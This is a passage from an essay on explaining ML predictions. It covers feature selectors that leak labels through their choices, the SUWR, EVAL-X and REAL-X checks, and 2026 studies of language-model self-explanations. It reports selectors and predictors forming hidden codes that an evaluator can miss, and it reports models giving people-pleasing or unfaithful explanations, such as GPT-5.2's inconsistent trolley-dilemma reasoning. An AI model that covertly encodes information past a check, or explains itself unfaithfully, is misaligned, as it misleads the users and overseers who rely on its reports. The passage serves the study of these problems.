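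The same measures suit a selector well because its output for each word is 1 or 0, so a rule can predict "picked", "not picked" or "either". The figures below are calculated from the shares that Zheng and colleagues published for their sampled selector, which picks 23.1 percent of all words. They use the simple definition of sharpness given above, without the original formula's correction for very common scores.

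| Rule for the selector | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picks adjectives | 10% | 70% | 77% |
| It skips pronouns and small words such as "the" | 46% | 99% | 23% |
| It may pick or skip a noun | 19% | 100% | 0% |

The rule about nouns is never wrong, but it is uninformative. Users need a better one, since nouns make up a third of the selected words. An analyst could divide nouns by how common they are, how much sentiment they carry or their role in the sentence, all of which Zhou and colleagues recorded for their words. A rule may also refer to the scores of other words in the sentence. For a selector, the rule could be that a noun is picked only if the adjective before it is also picked. The analyst could then test the rules on pairs like the one with "strong" and "solid" and count how often they predict the new mask.

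Such rules might even make an unstable selector understandable. Zhou and colleagues point out that two nearly identical inputs should get different explanations if the model treats them differently. A decision tree, which applies a series of tests to an input, may send the two down different branches at the first test. A user who knows that test can predict the difference. The selector's changes are a problem for users mainly because nobody has found a rule that predicts them.

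Zhou and colleagues measured how well their rules fit the classifier's word scores, but not how well people predict with them. *Rules or Weights?* did test people's predictions. It asked 340 people to predict a model's classification of wines or mushrooms using a decision tree, a list of weights or both. The tree helped more with mushrooms, and the weights helped more with wine, where the features had a more linear effect. People also predicted significantly worse when they had to remember the tree than when they could read it. Someone predicting selections should therefore be able to see the rules, and the best format may depend on the selector.

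### A selector that sees only what it has picked

A different approach is to change the selector so that there is less to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg would let the model predict first and choose words afterwards, which keeps the selector from influencing the label but leaves the prediction itself unexplained. Oosterhuis and colleagues keep the original order and restrict what the selector can see. Their method is called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR, and it works in rounds:

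1. All features of the input start out hidden, and the mask is empty.
2. The selector looks at the features revealed so far and computes a probability of stopping. A random draw with that probability decides whether it stops.
3. If it continues, it uses the same revealed features to choose one or more new ones. The software reveals them and adds them to the mask.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the selector stops or reaches a fixed number of rounds. The predictor then receives the revealed features and outputs the label.

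Suppose an input has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 only if both are 1. The selector always reveals the first feature, and reveals the second only if the first is 1. The predictor is always right, and the selector reveals 1.5 features on average. A reader who sees only the first feature knows why the second is missing, because a 0 in the first means the label must be 0.

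The method can't leak because a hidden feature never influences a decision. The probability of a sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities at each step, and each of those depends only on features revealed earlier, all of which are in the final mask. The probability of the mask therefore depends only on the values it shows, which is the no-leakage condition. This is also why the selector can't take back a choice. If it could reveal a word and then drop it, the dropped word would have influenced the selection without appearing in it.

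Applied to reviews, this would give users a firm rule that replacing a word the selector left out could not change the probability of that selection. If the selector always made the same choice in the same situation, the mask would stay the same. Most words in a review are left out, so this rule would settle many of the cases that confused Zheng and colleagues' participants. Replacing a picked word could still change every later choice.

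A reader can also follow the selection step by step. Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate this with small pictures of clothing, which the selector revealed in patches of nine pixels. For a picture of a sandal, the predictor already had the right answer after the third patch, but the selector revealed more before stopping. The predictor classified trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one at the top. They describe such a sequence as a narrative of how the prediction came about.

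The networks that choose the next patch are still black boxes, but each choice is easier to study than a whole mask. The first choice follows the same probabilities for every input, so a few examples are enough to learn it if one patch is much more likely than the others. The second choice depends only on what the first revealed. The number of possible cases grows with each further choice. The experiments measured accuracy and the quality of the selections, but did not test whether people can predict the next choice.

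The restriction did not reduce accuracy on new data in these experiments. On three artificial tasks in which one feature determines which others matter, SUWR scored between 0.81 and 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every positive case above every negative one. The best of four other methods on each task scored between 0.79 and 0.88, and a model given the correct selection of features scored between 0.82 and 0.90. SUWR also revealed the controlling feature every time. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage gives the other methods more ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

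A selector that doesn't leak must reveal more features to be as accurate as one that does. In another experiment, a leaking method called TabNet predicted a label perfectly from only two of ten features, although those two values alone don't contain enough information to do so. A selector that doesn't leak must also choose its first feature before seeing any of the input. In a review, the most informative word can be anywhere, so the first words revealed may often be useless ones such as "the". If the selector reveals one word per round, picking a fifth of a 145-word beer review takes 29 rounds. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and small images, so its accuracy on reviews is still unknown.

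### Checks from outside

Developers can also leave the selector unchanged and test whether its choice of features encodes the label. Jethani and colleagues exposed such encoding in L2X with EVAL-X, a separate network that predicts the label from part of the input. During EVAL-X's training, the software randomly keeps or hides each feature, regardless of the input. The choice of features then carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from their values. After training, EVAL-X receives the features that the selector picked. If the model's own predictor does much better than EVAL-X on the same features, it is probably using information encoded in the selector's choice.

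This design avoids the weaknesses of two simpler checks. A network trained on complete inputs may fail on a selection just because its training included no inputs with most features missing. A new network trained on the selector's output would not have this problem, but it could learn the code too.

The same idea can also prevent encoding during training. In REAL-X, the predictor learns from random selections, as the evaluator does, and the selector has to find features that this predictor can use. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code together. Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with three methods that train both parts jointly, using handwritten digits:

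| Method | Correct according to its own predictor | Correct according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor and the evaluator are trained in the same way. The evaluator's training also keeps each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, so about 392 remain visible and a selection of a single pixel practically never occurs. Part of the drop for L2X could therefore come from the evaluator predicting poorly from single pixels. However, Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with separate networks trained for particular sets of features and found similar results.

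Radiologists also preferred REAL-X. Two of them ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This shows that the regions made medical sense to the radiologists, but they could already see the selections when they judged them, so it doesn't show that they could have predicted which regions the selector would choose.

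However, REAL-X was one of the four methods that Oosterhuis and colleagues found to leak. Its selector reads the whole input and can still choose features that push the predictor towards a label the selector has already chosen. EVAL-X can also miss this. If a hidden classifier classifies a mixed review as positive and the selector then picks "warm funny charming", EVAL-X will also predict "positive" and won't detect the leak.

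A good score therefore rules out the crudest codes, which is useful for developers to know before they show users any examples. But it doesn't teach anyone the selection rule. A user who knows that the evaluator agrees with the predictor on 87 percent of inputs still can't tell whether the selector will pick "face" in the next review.

### Explanations in words

Language models can describe their reasons in sentences, and those sentences might express a rule that highlights leave out. Three studies from 2026 measured whether these self-explanations help someone predict the model's other answers. In each study, the predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a related question, with and without the explanation.

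Of the three studies, only Hong and Roth's used human predictors. GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with about 700 answers in each round. The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned that school lunch programmes serve eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

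Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more, between 15 and 30 points. They may be better at using the text, or they may share knowledge and tendencies with the model they are predicting. Either way, we can't infer from their gains how much people would benefit.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of these tests, with 18 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They described cases from existing data in words, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked each model for a verdict and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its verdict on a second real case that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanation corrected:

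gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 25 percent. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, and their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 percent across the models for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model could. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same verdict. This reduced the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information that other models lack, but most of the gain comes from having any sensible explanation of the verdict.

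For the ten models with published figures, between 6 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

The third study, also by Hong and Roth, compared self-explanations with highlights put into words. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The highlights came from a method that removes parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. A template turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

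| What GPT-5-mini received | Change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential word or words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The sentence and its most influential words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Highlights that a language model rewrote as fluent text | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| An explanation that the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
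| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The first row is the closest to a selector's rationale, and it shows no benefit. Isolated words apparently give too little context to predict an answer, which is a reason to prefer selectors that pick sentences or passages. Step-by-step reasoning did help, but much of its value comes from what it reveals about the passage rather than about the particular model. One model's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted that model's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers.

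Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such explanations reflect how a model decides, calling them highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to give answers that people want to hear. They also consider the usual tests unsuitable, because many of them edit the input and check how the output changes, but a language model's answer may change even when the input is repeated exactly or only a comma is removed.

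Mayne and colleagues answer some of these objections. They used real cases instead of artificial edits and estimated, for two models, how much random variation limits the result. For one of them, even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 77.8 percent, compared with the 35.6 percent they measured, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Models' own explanations also had an advantage over those by other models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no access at all to their own process. But the advantage is small, and an explanation can improve predictions on average without describing the process correctly. Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that a convincing but wrong explanation can do harm, as the dilemma with the car shows.

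None of these studies explained a selector. The selectors that Zheng and colleagues trained can't produce sentences, so another model would have to describe them from examples, and such descriptions have often failed on new texts. Alternatively, a language model could select the words itself and give its reasons. In both cases, the explanation would have to be specific enough to predict a mask. For example, "I picked the words that express the reviewer's opinion" is too vague, because it fits both answers to the question about "strong" and "solid". To help a user choose between those answers, the explanation would have to state why the selector picks "face" and "remember" after one of these adjectives and not after the other.
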